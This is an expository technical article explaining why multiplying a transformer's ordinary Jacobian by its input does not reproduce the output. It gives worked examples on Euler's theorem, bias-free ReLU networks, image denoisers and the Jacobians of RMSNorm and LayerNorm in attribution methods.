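# Why the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce a transformer's output

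## Jacobians, linear approximation and the parts of a transformer

The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and several outputs is the matrix of its first derivatives. It has one row for each output and one column for each input, and each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input while the other inputs stay fixed. A neural network is a function of this kind, usually with thousands of inputs and outputs. Training software computes derivatives automatically, so a researcher can obtain the Jacobian of even a large language model at any input.

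Researchers use the Jacobian to predict how a network's output would change if its input changed slightly. Some also want to use it to work out how much each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to the actual output. This would be easier if multiplying the Jacobian by the input gave the output, because the product would split the output into one share per input. The product does equal the output in some deep networks, but not in the transformers behind current language models, even though the derivatives are correct.

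### A two-input example

Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, 3x₁ + x₂).

The derivatives of x₁x₂ are x₂ and x₁, and those of 3x₁ + x₂ are 3 and 1. At the input x = (2, 3), the output is (6, 9) and the Jacobian J(x) has rows (3, 2) and (3, 1).

The main use of the matrix is the first-order approximation. If the input moves from x to x + δ, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

If both inputs grow by 0.1, the formula predicts (6.5, 9.4) and the true output is (6.51, 9.4). If both grow by 1, the formula predicts 11 for the first output, but the true value is 12. The first output's error is therefore a hundred times smaller when the change is ten times smaller. The second output has no error however large the change, because 3x₁ + x₂ is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere.

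Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write the same expansion for a language model, with an internal activation as the input and the rest of the network as the function. They caution that the approximation becomes exact only as the change shrinks to nothing, and that its usable range narrows where the function curves sharply. The width of that range in practice has to be measured. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the response of transformer layers with the first-order prediction for 46 randomly selected Jacobians, scaling a perturbation vector by factors between −0.5 and 0.5. The error was about 5 per cent for factors smaller than 0.1 in size, so the ordinary Jacobian is a good approximation at least for small changes to a single layer.

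### Reconstruction and the offset

When δ is zero, the linear approximation becomes f(x) = f(x). It is exact at x for every differentiable function because the formula already contains the output. Reproducing the output from the Jacobian is a stronger condition. It requires the product J(x)x, called the reconstruction, to equal f(x) with no f(x) term added.

In the example the reconstruction is (3·2 + 2·3, 3·2 + 1·3) = (12, 9). The second output comes back correctly. The first comes back as 12 instead of 6, since the product x₁x₂ responds to each of its two factors and the sum therefore counts it twice. The part of the output that the reconstruction misses is the offset:

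offset = f(x) − J(x)x.

Here it is (−6, 0).

Geometrically, the offset is the value that the tangent approximation at x gives for an input of zero. Setting δ = −x in the first-order approximation moves the input to zero and gives f(x) − J(x)x, which is the offset. Reconstruction succeeds when this value is zero. Good accuracy near x cannot guarantee that, because the change from x to zero is as large as the input itself.

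Even when the first-order approximation is accurate away from x, the reconstruction, which multiplies the Jacobian by x, may not equal the output. For f(x) = 2x + 5, the approximation is exact for every δ, but the reconstruction is 2x and misses the 5. For the length of a vector, √(x₁² + x₂²), the reconstruction is exact but the approximation is not. At (3, 4) the derivatives are 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstruction is 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5, the correct length. At (4, 3) the length is still 5, but the approximation made at (3, 4) gives 4.8.

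Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, describe the same split as two notions of importance. A feature can matter because changing it would greatly change the output, or because it makes a large numerical contribution to the output, where the contributions of all features must add up to the output. They discuss a case in which the two notions disagree completely: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the derivative is 0. The derivative is correct, since small changes to x don't change the output, but the reconstruction is 0, so the offset accounts for the whole output.

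Srinivas and Fleuret call the offset, the part of the output that the input's derivatives don't account for, an "implicit bias". *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) writes a ReLU network as f(y) = A_y y + b_y, where A_y is the Jacobian at the input y, and calls b_y the "net bias". Both names suggest a constant built into the network. That is roughly true of ReLU networks, although the net bias changes with the input. The example above has an offset of −6 even though it contains no constant.

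### One layer of a transformer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025), which works out the derivatives of a small GPT-like network by hand, starts with each token as an integer that selects one row of a learned table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of numbers. The model can't be differentiated with respect to an integer, so the "input" x of its Jacobian refers to the embeddings, not the tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 entries (Golden, 2025, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*).

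From there on each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. In the pre-norm layout this happens twice per layer:

m = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x′ = m + Feedforward(Norm(m))

Pre-norm is named for the normalisation before each of the two blocks. The original transformer normalised after each addition instead, but *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that pre-norm is now more common. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same sequence of steps for the LLaMA family.

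**Normalisation.** The usual choice in recent models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its own entries:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of xⱼ² + ε).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, γ is a vector of learned weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) specifies a small model with ε set to 10⁻⁶. With every entry of γ equal to one and ε left out, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation, and usually multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned constant.

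**Attention.** This is where information passes between positions. Attention runs in several parallel heads. Each head multiplies the normalised vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives that position a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own, and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key. These are the attention scores. The softmax then turns the scores s into attention weights p, positive numbers that sum to one:

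pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Another learned matrix maps the combined output of all heads back to the width of the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and the head outputs that token's value. At later positions, the tokens affect the output both by supplying the values and by determining the weights.

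**The feedforward block.** It treats each position separately. In the original design a matrix expands the vector, a ReLU acts on every entry, and another matrix brings the vector back to its old width. Most current models use a gated version instead, which *nGPT* (2024) lays out for its baseline transformer. Two matrices turn the normalised vector into two intermediate vectors, a and b. The block then forms

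a ⊙ b ⊙ σ(b), with σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ),

and a third matrix maps the result back. The function σ is the sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1. The factor b ⊙ σ(b) goes by the names SiLU and Swish, and the whole product by SwiGLU. A gate, in this setting, is a factor that depends on the input and multiplies another signal. The sigmoid gates b, and Swish as a whole gates a. Both gates move when the input moves, as the factors did in x₁x₂.

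After the last layer, the model normalises once more, and the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Papers define the output f(x) differently. Golden uses the predicted output embedding, the vector from which the model computes these scores. Attribution studies more often use a single score, such as that of the predicted token.

### Several tokens at once

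A prompt of k tokens has k embeddings, x₁ to x_k, and the output has a separate Jacobian J_i with respect to each one. In Llama 3.2 3B, each J_i is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, with more than nine million entries. When one token's embedding changes slightly, the change in the output is approximately J_i times the change in the embedding. The attribution methods of *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) rely on this. When several tokens change together, their first-order effects add. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) writes out this sum for models that take images as well as text, with one term J_i(x_i′ − x_i) for each visual token.

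The reconstruction follows the same pattern:

J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k, compared with f(x₁, …, x_k).

This is the earlier definition with the embeddings stacked into one long vector and the matrices set side by side. Each J_i multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt, so changing the last word generally changes the first word's matrix.

### Gradient × input, conservation and freezing

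When the output f is a single number, the Jacobian is one row, the gradient. Gradient × input gives each input element xᵢ an attribution score of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, the element multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) credits the method to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) and Ancona and colleagues (2018). Conservation, also called completeness, requires such scores to sum to the output. This lets Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat each input as contributing a share of the prediction.

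The gradient × input scores sum to J(x)x by construction. They satisfy conservation exactly when the offset is zero, which is also the condition for J(x)x to reproduce the output. In the two-input example, the scores for the first output are 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, which sum to 12, while the output is only 6.

Freezing, or detaching, means treating a computed quantity as a constant while taking derivatives. This changes the derivatives but not the network's output. For the product x₁x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ frozen at 3, the derivatives are 3 and 0. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 3·2 + 0·3 = 6, the correct output, but the zero derivative omits the output's dependence on x₂. Ali and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the denominator of LayerNorm. Golden also freezes the gates and calls the resulting matrix the detached Jacobian. The ordinary Jacobian is the matrix of true derivatives,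 with nothing frozen.

### Two kinds of deep network

Mohan and colleagues built networks that remove noise from photographs, including one with 20 convolutional layers, and removed every additive constant from them. In these networks, the ordinary Jacobian times the noisy image equals the cleaned image. Many open-weight language models also have no additive constants in their linear layers, yet in Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the reconstruction from the ordinary Jacobian is far from the model's output.

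Golden's two papers explain the failure differently. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* attributes it to the transformer's nonlinearity. Transformers are nonlinear, but ReLU networks are too, so nonlinearity alone cannot explain the difference. *Equivalent Linear Mappings* gives the narrower explanation that the transformer is not homogeneous of degree 1, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number does not multiply its output by the same number. Depth does not explain the difference, since the denoising networks are also deep. The remaining candidates are the parts that a transformer has and a plain ReLU network lacks: division by the size of the current vector, gates that vary smoothly with the input, and attention weights that change with the tokens.

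## When the Jacobian times the input equals the output

The product J(x)x is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled up. It equals the output when scaling the input up by a small percentage increases the output by the same percentage. ReLU networks without bias terms behave this way at every input.

### The radial derivative

Multiply every entry of an input x by the same positive number t. As t rises from 0 to 1, the point tx moves along a straight line from zero to x, and for larger t it continues outwards in the same direction. Entry j of tx changes at the rate xⱼ. By the chain rule, output i changes at the rate

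d/dt fᵢ(tx) = Σⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ · xⱼ, with the derivatives taken at tx.

At t = 1 the derivatives are those at x, and the sum is row i of the Jacobian times the input. For all outputs together,

J(x)x = d/dt f(tx) at t = 1.

This is the radial derivative, so named because the line runs outwards from zero.

In the earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, 3x₁ + x₂), the outputs at (2t, 3t) are 6t² and 9t. Their derivatives at t = 1 are 12 and 9, the same values as the Jacobian times the input (2, 3). If both inputs grow by 1 per cent, the first output rises by about 2 per cent, from 6 to 6.1206, and the second by exactly 1 per cent, from 9 to 9.09.

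The formula also gives a way to estimate J(x)x without computing a Jacobian. The estimate is the network's output at 1.001x minus its output at x, divided by 0.001. This takes only two runs of the network, even for a language model whose Jacobians have millions of entries.

### Euler's theorem

Suppose f is homogeneous of degree k, so that f(tx) = tᵏf(x) for every positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives

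J(tx)x = k tᵏ⁻¹ f(x),

and setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

J(x)x = k f(x).

The offset is then (1 − k) f(x). The table applies the theorem to three functions at the input (2, 8).

| Function | Degree | Output | Derivatives | J(x)x | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(x₁x₂) | 1 | 4 | 1 and 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| x₂/x₁ | 0 | 4 | −2 and 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 16 | 8 and 2 | 32 | −16 |

Doubling both inputs doubles √(x₁x₂), leaves the ratio unchanged and multiplies the product by four. The ratio changes when either input changes alone, but the two terms of its reconstruction are −4 and 4, which sum to zero. Normalisation has degree 0 like the ratio, apart from the effect of its small constant ε. The product of two degree-1 signals has degree 2.

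Many functions have no single degree. If a function is a sum of homogeneous parts, the theorem applies to each part, so the reconstruction multiplies each part by its degree. For f(x) = x² + 3x + 5, the reconstruction is 2x² + 3x. At x = 2 the output is 15 and the reconstruction is 14. The error is small only because the extra 4 from x² nearly offsets the missing constant 5, and at x = √5 the two cancel exactly.

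One successful reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about a function. Success at every input is conclusive, because the theorem also works in reverse. The derivative of f(tx)/t with respect to t is

(J(tx)tx − f(tx)) / t².

If the Jacobian reconstructs the output all along the line, the derivative of f(tx)/t with respect to t is zero, so f(tx)/t stays constant and f(tx) = t f(x). A function whose Jacobian reconstructs its output everywhere must therefore be homogeneous of degree 1.

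### ReLU networks without biases

A bias is a learned constant that a layer adds to its result. Without one, a linear layer has degree 1, since W(tx) = tWx. ReLU also has degree 1, because multiplying a number by a positive t never changes its sign. Applying degree-1 functions one after another gives a degree-1 function, so any number of these layers can be stacked. The sum of two degree-1 functions also has degree 1, so the network can include skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's, and still have degree 1. Mohan and colleagues prove that their denoisers have degree 1 by moving the factor t through the layers one at a time.

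These networks are also linear within each region of input space, which is more than degree 1 requires. For a given input, ReLU multiplies each hidden unit by 1 if its value is positive and by 0 if it is negative. With those ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D, a network with one hidden layer is

f(x) = W₂ D W₁ x.

D depends on the input only through the signs of the hidden units. Within a region where no sign changes, D is constant and its derivative is zero, so the network multiplies its input by the fixed matrix W₂DW₁, and that matrix is the Jacobian. On the boundary between two regions, the network's derivative generally doesn't exist, and software uses a value set by convention.

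Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

f = 2h₁ + 3h₂.

At (5, 1) the hidden values are 6 and 3, and the output is 21. Both units are active, so the gradient is 2·(1, 1) + 3·(1, −2) = (5, −4), and the reconstruction is 5·5 − 4·1 = 21. At (2, 3) the second unit is −4 before ReLU, which sets it to zero. The output is 2·5 = 10, the gradient is (2, 2), and the reconstruction is 2·2 + 2·3 = 10.

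The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 2x₂ divide the plane into four wedges that meet at zero. Multiplying an input by a positive number keeps it in the same wedge, so the gradient stays the same. Adding another input can move it into a different wedge. For example, the outputs for (5, 1) and (2, 3) add up to 31, but the output for their sum, (7, 4), is 22. The network as a whole is therefore nonlinear, even though the reconstruction is exact in each wedge.

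### Adding a bias

Adding a bias of 1 to the second unit gives h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1). At (5, 1), this raises the unit's value from 3 to 4 and the output from 21 to 24. The gradient is still (5, −4) and the reconstruction is still 21, so the offset is 3, which is the bias of 1 times the weight of 3 that follows it. At (2, 3), the unit is at −3 before the ReLU, so the bias has no effect and the offset is zero. In a ReLU network, the offset is the sum of the biases that reach the output, each multiplied by the weights on the way, and it changes when units switch on or off.

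With biases, scaling the input can also switch a unit on or off. Before the ReLU, the altered unit has the value 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) but −1 at (2, 2), so it is off at the second point. The regions are no longer wedges that meet at zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret restore the exact sum by treating the biases as extra inputs. If all inputs and all biases grow by the factor t, every hidden value grows by t, and so does the output. The network has degree 1 in the inputs and biases taken together, and Euler's theorem gives

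f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

In the example, the derivative with respect to the bias is 3, so the bias contributes 3·1 and the total is 21 + 3 = 24. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient together with all the bias terms the full-gradient representation. In this representation of their function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the offset is the entire output, the outer constant contributes 1 and the inner one contributes 0.

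They keep the bias terms because scores for the inputs alone cannot, in general, both stay the same throughout a linear region and be complete. They define completeness loosely, to mean that the output can be worked out from the scores and the input. A linear function of D inputs with a constant term has D + 1 parameters, and D scores cannot hold them all. The gradient stays the same throughout a region but omits the constant term.

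Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the line from a reference input to x, accounts for the full change in output between them. However, its scores can rank the inputs differently at two points in the same linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With zero as the reference, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), although the function is 3x₁ + x₂ at both points. A ReLU network without biases avoids this problem because its gradient is constant in each linear region and, multiplied by the input, equals the output.

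Srinivas and Fleuret extend the representation to other activation functions by adding an implicit bias for each nonlinear unit, equal to the unit's output minus its derivative times its input. For a sigmoid with input 2, the output is 0.88 and the derivative times the input is 0.21, so the implicit bias is 0.67. The total is correct by definition, but this is weaker than the result for learned biases because the 0.67 depends on the input, and listing it as a bias does not show which inputs it came from.

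For convolutional networks, FullGrad combines the terms into a single importance map. It takes absolute values and rescales each layer's map before adding them, so the finished map no longer sums to the output, although the separate terms still do.

### Measuring complexity

Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) made early use of the identity in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*, though largely for purposes other than explaining single predictions. They wrote a ReLU network without biases as a separate linear system for each input by setting the rows of each weight matrix that belong to inactive units to zero and multiplying the matrices together. The product is the Jacobian, and multiplying it by the input gives the output. They showed that this equality also holds with convolution, average pooling and max pooling, but that for sigmoid and tanh units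 the Jacobian is only an approximation. A network with H hidden units can produce at most 2ᴴ different Jacobians, or four in the two-unit example.

To compare networks, Wang and colleagues took one output, such as the score for one image class, computed its gradient for every image in a dataset, and stacked the gradients as rows of a matrix. For the 10,000 validation images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this matrix has 10,000 rows and 3,072 columns. Its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the network were linear, all rows would be equal and only one singular value would be nonzero. Many large singular values mean that the network applies very different linear maps to different images. Wang and colleagues divided the singular values by the largest one and added up the top tenth to get a complexity score.

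On CIFAR-10, with the number of hidden units fixed, the score rose from 5.99 for one layer to 21.40 for four, while accuracy rose from 53.94 to 56.34 per cent. A convolutional network scored 59.65 and reached 73.77 per cent accuracy. Averaging three of the plain networks gave higher accuracy than any of them had alone (57.60 per cent), but a score of only 8.75. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging suppresses the parts on which the networks disagree and so yields a simpler function. The score is therefore better evidence of complexity than of accuracy.

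### Image denoisers

Mohan and colleagues came to the identity by studying why existing denoising networks worked well at the noise levels used in training but badly at others. The net bias, their name for the offset, was small within the training range but grew sharply beyond it, where the denoising failed. Removing the biases solved the problem in all four kinds of network they tested. One bias-free network trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, still worked well at 90.

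Homogeneity of degree 1 explains part of this generalisation. If the network cleans an image with noise of 10, it must clean a copy five times as bright with noise of 50 equally well, relative to the brightness. This doesn't guarantee that it can handle noise of 50 at the original brightness, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their observations don't fully explain the generalisation. Removing biases wasn't enough to make networks generalise to new levels of blur.

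One of the four networks, DnCNN, contains batch normalisation, which during training subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed over a batch of images. Mohan and colleagues removed its additive terms and kept its scaling. With this scaling, the network can be homogeneous of degree 1 only if the variance is fixed. Standard batch normalisation fixes it after training, using a stored variance to divide each channel by the same number for every image. Dividing by the standard deviation of the current image would instead give degree 0.

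With no offset, each row of the Jacobian holds the weights that produce one pixel of the cleaned image from the pixels of the noisy one. In the examples Mohan and colleagues plotted, the weights sum to one, average over uniform areas without crossing edges, and spread more widely as the noise increases. The singular values show that the network discards most directions in the input. For patches of 1,600 pixels, the effective number of directions it keeps falls roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level, but those directions still contain almost all the clean image.

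Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, applied the same analysis to the denoisers inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They treated the Jacobian as symmetric, which is exact for the best possible denoiser and approximately true of trained ones. Its eigenvectors eₖ, directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, then form a set of perpendicular patterns. For a noisy image y and a denoiser without biases,

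f(y) = J(y)y = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

The term ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of pattern k in the image, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the fraction the network keeps. Both the patterns and the fractions change with the image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the patterns oscillate along contours and across uniform areas. Similar patterns appeared when they trained networks on artificial images for which they are not optimal, so the patterns seem to come from the network as well as from photographs. They also trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of faces. When the sets were small, each denoiser memorised its own images, but with about 100,000 images in each set, the two learned nearly the same function.

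Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that even when a network has biases, a small eigenvalue identifies a change to the input that barely affects the output. Their analysis requires the offset to be zero only when it treats λₖ⟨y, eₖ⟩eₖ as a share of the finished image.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) builds on the degree-1 argument and removes the biases from a network made of ConvNeXt blocks, a more recent convolutional design.

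### Gene expression and inherited traits

The research company Arcadia Science applied the method to biology in 2025. *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (Golden, Sandler and York, 2025) describes two applications, both using networks without biases. One of them, *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025), uses simulated data in which the true effect of each gene variant on a trait is known. Averaging the Jacobian over the test data recovered the separate effects of the variants, and averaging it over the possible combinations of two variants at a time recovered their interactions. Both are averages of slopes, which measure change, so they would not strictly need J(x)x to equal the output.

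The other application depends on reconstruction. UMAP is a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, usually with similar items close together. Arcadia Science's *From black box to glass box* (2025) trains a network to place bone-marrow cells on such a map from 50 numbers that summarise each cell's gene activity. The Jacobian times those 50 numbers gives the cell's two coordinates with a maximum error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The researchers then converted the contributions of the 50 numbers into contributions from individual genes. Many genes picked out by a standard method, which looks for differences in activity between cell types, did not stand out in the Jacobian. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Jacobian describes what the network used to place each cell.

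Arcadia Science attributes the exact match to homogeneity of degree 1 and Euler's theorem, but the match is exact because the published code freezes the variance in four LayerNorm layers whenever it computes the Jacobian of the trained network. Those layers divide by a standard deviation computed from the current cell, so doubling all 50 inputs leaves the cell's position on the map unchanged, apart from the effect of a constant of 10⁻¹² under the square root. The network therefore has degree 0, and its ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the input, would reconstruct almost none of the output.

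## Normalisation layers remove the component that reconstruction needs

Without ε, RMSNorm is homogeneous of degree 0, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive constant leaves its output unchanged. By Euler's theorem, its Jacobian multiplied by the input is then zero. With ε included, this product is only a small fraction of the output.

### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Write the layer as

y = γ ⊙ x / r, with r² = m + ε,

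where m is the mean of the squared entries of x. If x has d entries, the derivative of r with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/(d r), and the quotient rule gives

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = γᵢ (δᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(d r³)).

The symbol δᵢⱼ is 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) gives the same expression for a layer without the learned weights γ, known as the gain. As a matrix,

J = diag(γ) (I − xxᵀ/(d r²)) / r.

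Here diag(γ) has the gain on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix, and xxᵀ has the product xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. RMSNorm normalises each token separately, so the Jacobian for a whole prompt has one such block per token and zeros elsewhere, as *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) describes.

The identity term comes from the numerator and the xxᵀ term from the denominator. Multiplied by x, the identity term gives γ ⊙ x/r, which is the correct output y. The other term subtracts y · m/r², because xᵀx equals d·m. Together,

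J(x)x = y (1 − m/(m + ε)) = y · ε/(m + ε).

Take x = (3, 4), with every entry of γ equal to one and ε left out. Then m is 12.5, r is about 3.54 and the output is about (0.849, 1.131). The Jacobian has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), all divided by 3.54. Before that division, the two entries of the reconstruction are

0.64·3 − 0.48·4 = 0

−0.48·3 + 0.36·4 = 0.

The offset is the entire output. The matrix has negative entries because raising one input increases the denominator that both outputs share, which lowers the other output.

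The Jacobian is nonzero, and it predicts other small changes well. If the input moves by (0.04, −0.03), at right angles to (3, 4), the Jacobian predicts an output change of (0.0113, −0.0085). The true change agrees to four decimal places.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) describes the matrix, when the gain is one, as a scaled projection that deletes the part of any change that points along x and multiplies the rest by 1/r. In Llama 3.2 3B, the projection deletes one of 3,072 directions. Everett studied how many directions survive in the Jacobians of deep, untrained feedforward networks and found that the projection contributed negligibly to the loss of directions. The reconstruction, however, loses all of x, because x lies entirely in the deleted direction.

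### The role of ε

The constant ε keeps the reconstruction from being exactly zero. The reconstructed fraction of the output is ε/(m + ε), which depends on the size of the input. The table uses a gain of one and ε = 10⁻⁶, the value in the small model from *Does the Mixer Matter?*

| Root mean square of the input | Length of the output, relative to its maximum | Share of the output reconstructed |
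|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 99.9998% | 0.0004% |

For very small inputs, ε dominates the denominator, so the layer divides by nearly the same number every time and behaves like a linear layer, with degree close to 1. For larger inputs, the degree falls towards 0. For an input with a root mean square of 1, the output reaches 99.5 per cent of its maximum length within the first hundredth of the line from zero to the input. This also matters for integrated gradients.

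Typical inputs to these layers fall at the bottom of the table. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) applies RMSNorm Jacobians in several model families, including Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and replaces any root mean square below 0.5 with 0.5. This floor limits the large derivatives that the factor 1/r produces for unusually small vectors, but it doesn't change the Jacobian for typical tokens, whose values are well above 0.5. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the Jacobian would reproduce only four millionths of the output for a token exactly at the floor.

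The share also tends to fall with depth, because m rises while ε stays the same. Everett calculates that in an untrained pre-norm network, the squared length of the residual stream grows by a roughly constant amount with each block. The share is therefore usually smallest at the final normalisation.

### LayerNorm

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, derive the Jacobian of LayerNorm without ε, gain or bias. For a vector of d entries with mean μ, standard deviation σ and output y, it is

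J = (I − yyᵀ/d − 11ᵀ/d) / σ,

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. The term with yyᵀ comes from the standard deviation and the term with 11ᵀ comes from the mean. Xu and colleagues show that the matrix sends both y and the vector of ones to zero. The input is a combination of these two vectors, x = μ1 + σy, so J(x)x is zero.

The vector (3, 4) is too short for a useful example, since LayerNorm turns any two unequal numbers into −1 and 1. For x = (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 2.16 and the output is about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The first row of the Jacobian is (8, −10, 2) divided by 21σ, and

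8·1 − 10·2 + 2·6 = 0.

The other rows also give zero. Scaling all deviations from the mean by the same factor does not change this LayerNorm output, and neither does adding the same number to every entry. Scaling the whole input combines these two changes.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula without the 11ᵀ term, which amounts to holding the mean constant while differentiating. This formula would reconstruct μ/σ in every entry (1.39 in this example), so it isn't the ordinary Jacobian of the layer.

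When ε is included, the reconstruction is the normalised vector multiplied by ε/(v + ε), where v is the variance of the entries. A gain multiplies both the output and the reconstruction, entry by entry, so it leaves this fraction unchanged. A learned bias β adds β to the offset. If β is 0.5 for every entry in the example, the output becomes about (−0.43, 0.04, 1.89) and the reconstruction is still zero. RMSNorm, as defined here, has no bias, so it avoids this second error.

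### Relevance collapse

Ali and colleagues state the same result in terms of attribution. Suppose that f is one number computed from the output y of a LayerNorm. Gradient × input can assign scores to the entries of y as well as to the entries of x, and Ali and colleagues call these scores relevance:

R(yⱼ) = yⱼ ∂f/∂yⱼ and R(xᵢ) = xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For the layer to conserve relevance, the two sets of scores must have the same total. By the chain rule, the total over x is the sum of (J(x)x)ⱼ ∂f/∂yⱼ. Since J(x)x is y times a small fraction, the total shrinks by that fraction. This is their Proposition 3.2:

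Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x]/(ε + Var[x])) Σⱼ R(yⱼ).

The proposition covers only the centring and division, not the gain or bias. Ali and colleagues prove it by treating the two steps separately. Subtracting the mean has degree 1 and conserves the total, so the loss comes entirely from the division. They describe the mean and variance as averages over a channel, whereas a transformer's LayerNorm usually averages over the entries of one token, but the algebra is the same in both cases.

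They call this effect "relevance collapse" and plot the relevance before and after it propagates through a LayerNorm. Conservation fails most severely when ε is small compared with the variance, as it usually is. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, a total relevance of 1 at the layer's output shrinks to about 10⁻⁶ at its input.

The individual scores can still be large. In the RMSNorm example, let f be the first output, 0.849. The scores at the layer's output are 0.849 and 0. At its input, they are 0.543 for the 3 and −0.543 for the 4. The second input score is negative because increasing the 4 raises the denominator and lowers f. The input scores correctly describe opposing effects on f, but they can't be shares of 0.849 because they sum to zero.

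### Why the derivative is right

The zero correctly describes the output's sensitivity to scaling the input. Without ε, RMSNorm gives the same output for (3, 4), (6, 8) and every vector on the line between them, so the radial derivative is zero. *DyLLM* (2026) proves that this invariance holds for any positive scaling factor, even when a linear layer without a bias comes between the scaling and the normalisation.

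The input still determines the output. If the denominator r is fixed at 3.54, the 3 contributes 0.849 and the 4 contributes 1.131. Fixing r ignores how it would change if the input were scaled. The ordinary Jacobian includes that change, and the resulting cancellation means it cannot be used to divide the output among the input components.

Invariance to scale affects training. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, considers a layer that normalises the product of a weight matrix and an input. Scaling the input doesn't change the gradient with respect to the weights, but scaling up the weights makes it smaller. Similarly, doubling the layer's own input halves the derivatives with respect to that input, because of the factor 1/r. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which analyses how small disturbances grow or shrink inside language models, argues that both the projection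 and the division by size counteract the stretching caused by attention and feedforward blocks.

Xu and colleagues tested whether training needs these derivatives. They compared LayerNorm without gain or bias with a version that computes the same output but treats the mean and standard deviation as constants when computing gradients. The version with constants did worse on six of eight datasets. On English–Vietnamese translation, its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, was 27.7, compared with 31.6 for the other version. On English–German translation, its training diverged. The two versions performed almost equally on a small image-classification task, and the version with constants did better on a parsing task.

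Xu and colleagues also froze the mean and the standard deviation separately. Freezing only the standard deviation harmed all four 12-layer models, which handled translation and language modelling, but slightly improved the four networks with three or four layers. They conclude that the derivative of the variance matters more in deeper networks, although the deep and shallow networks also performed different tasks. Their proof suggests that the derivatives help because the mean's derivative centres the gradient on zero and the standard deviation's derivative reduces the gradient's spread.

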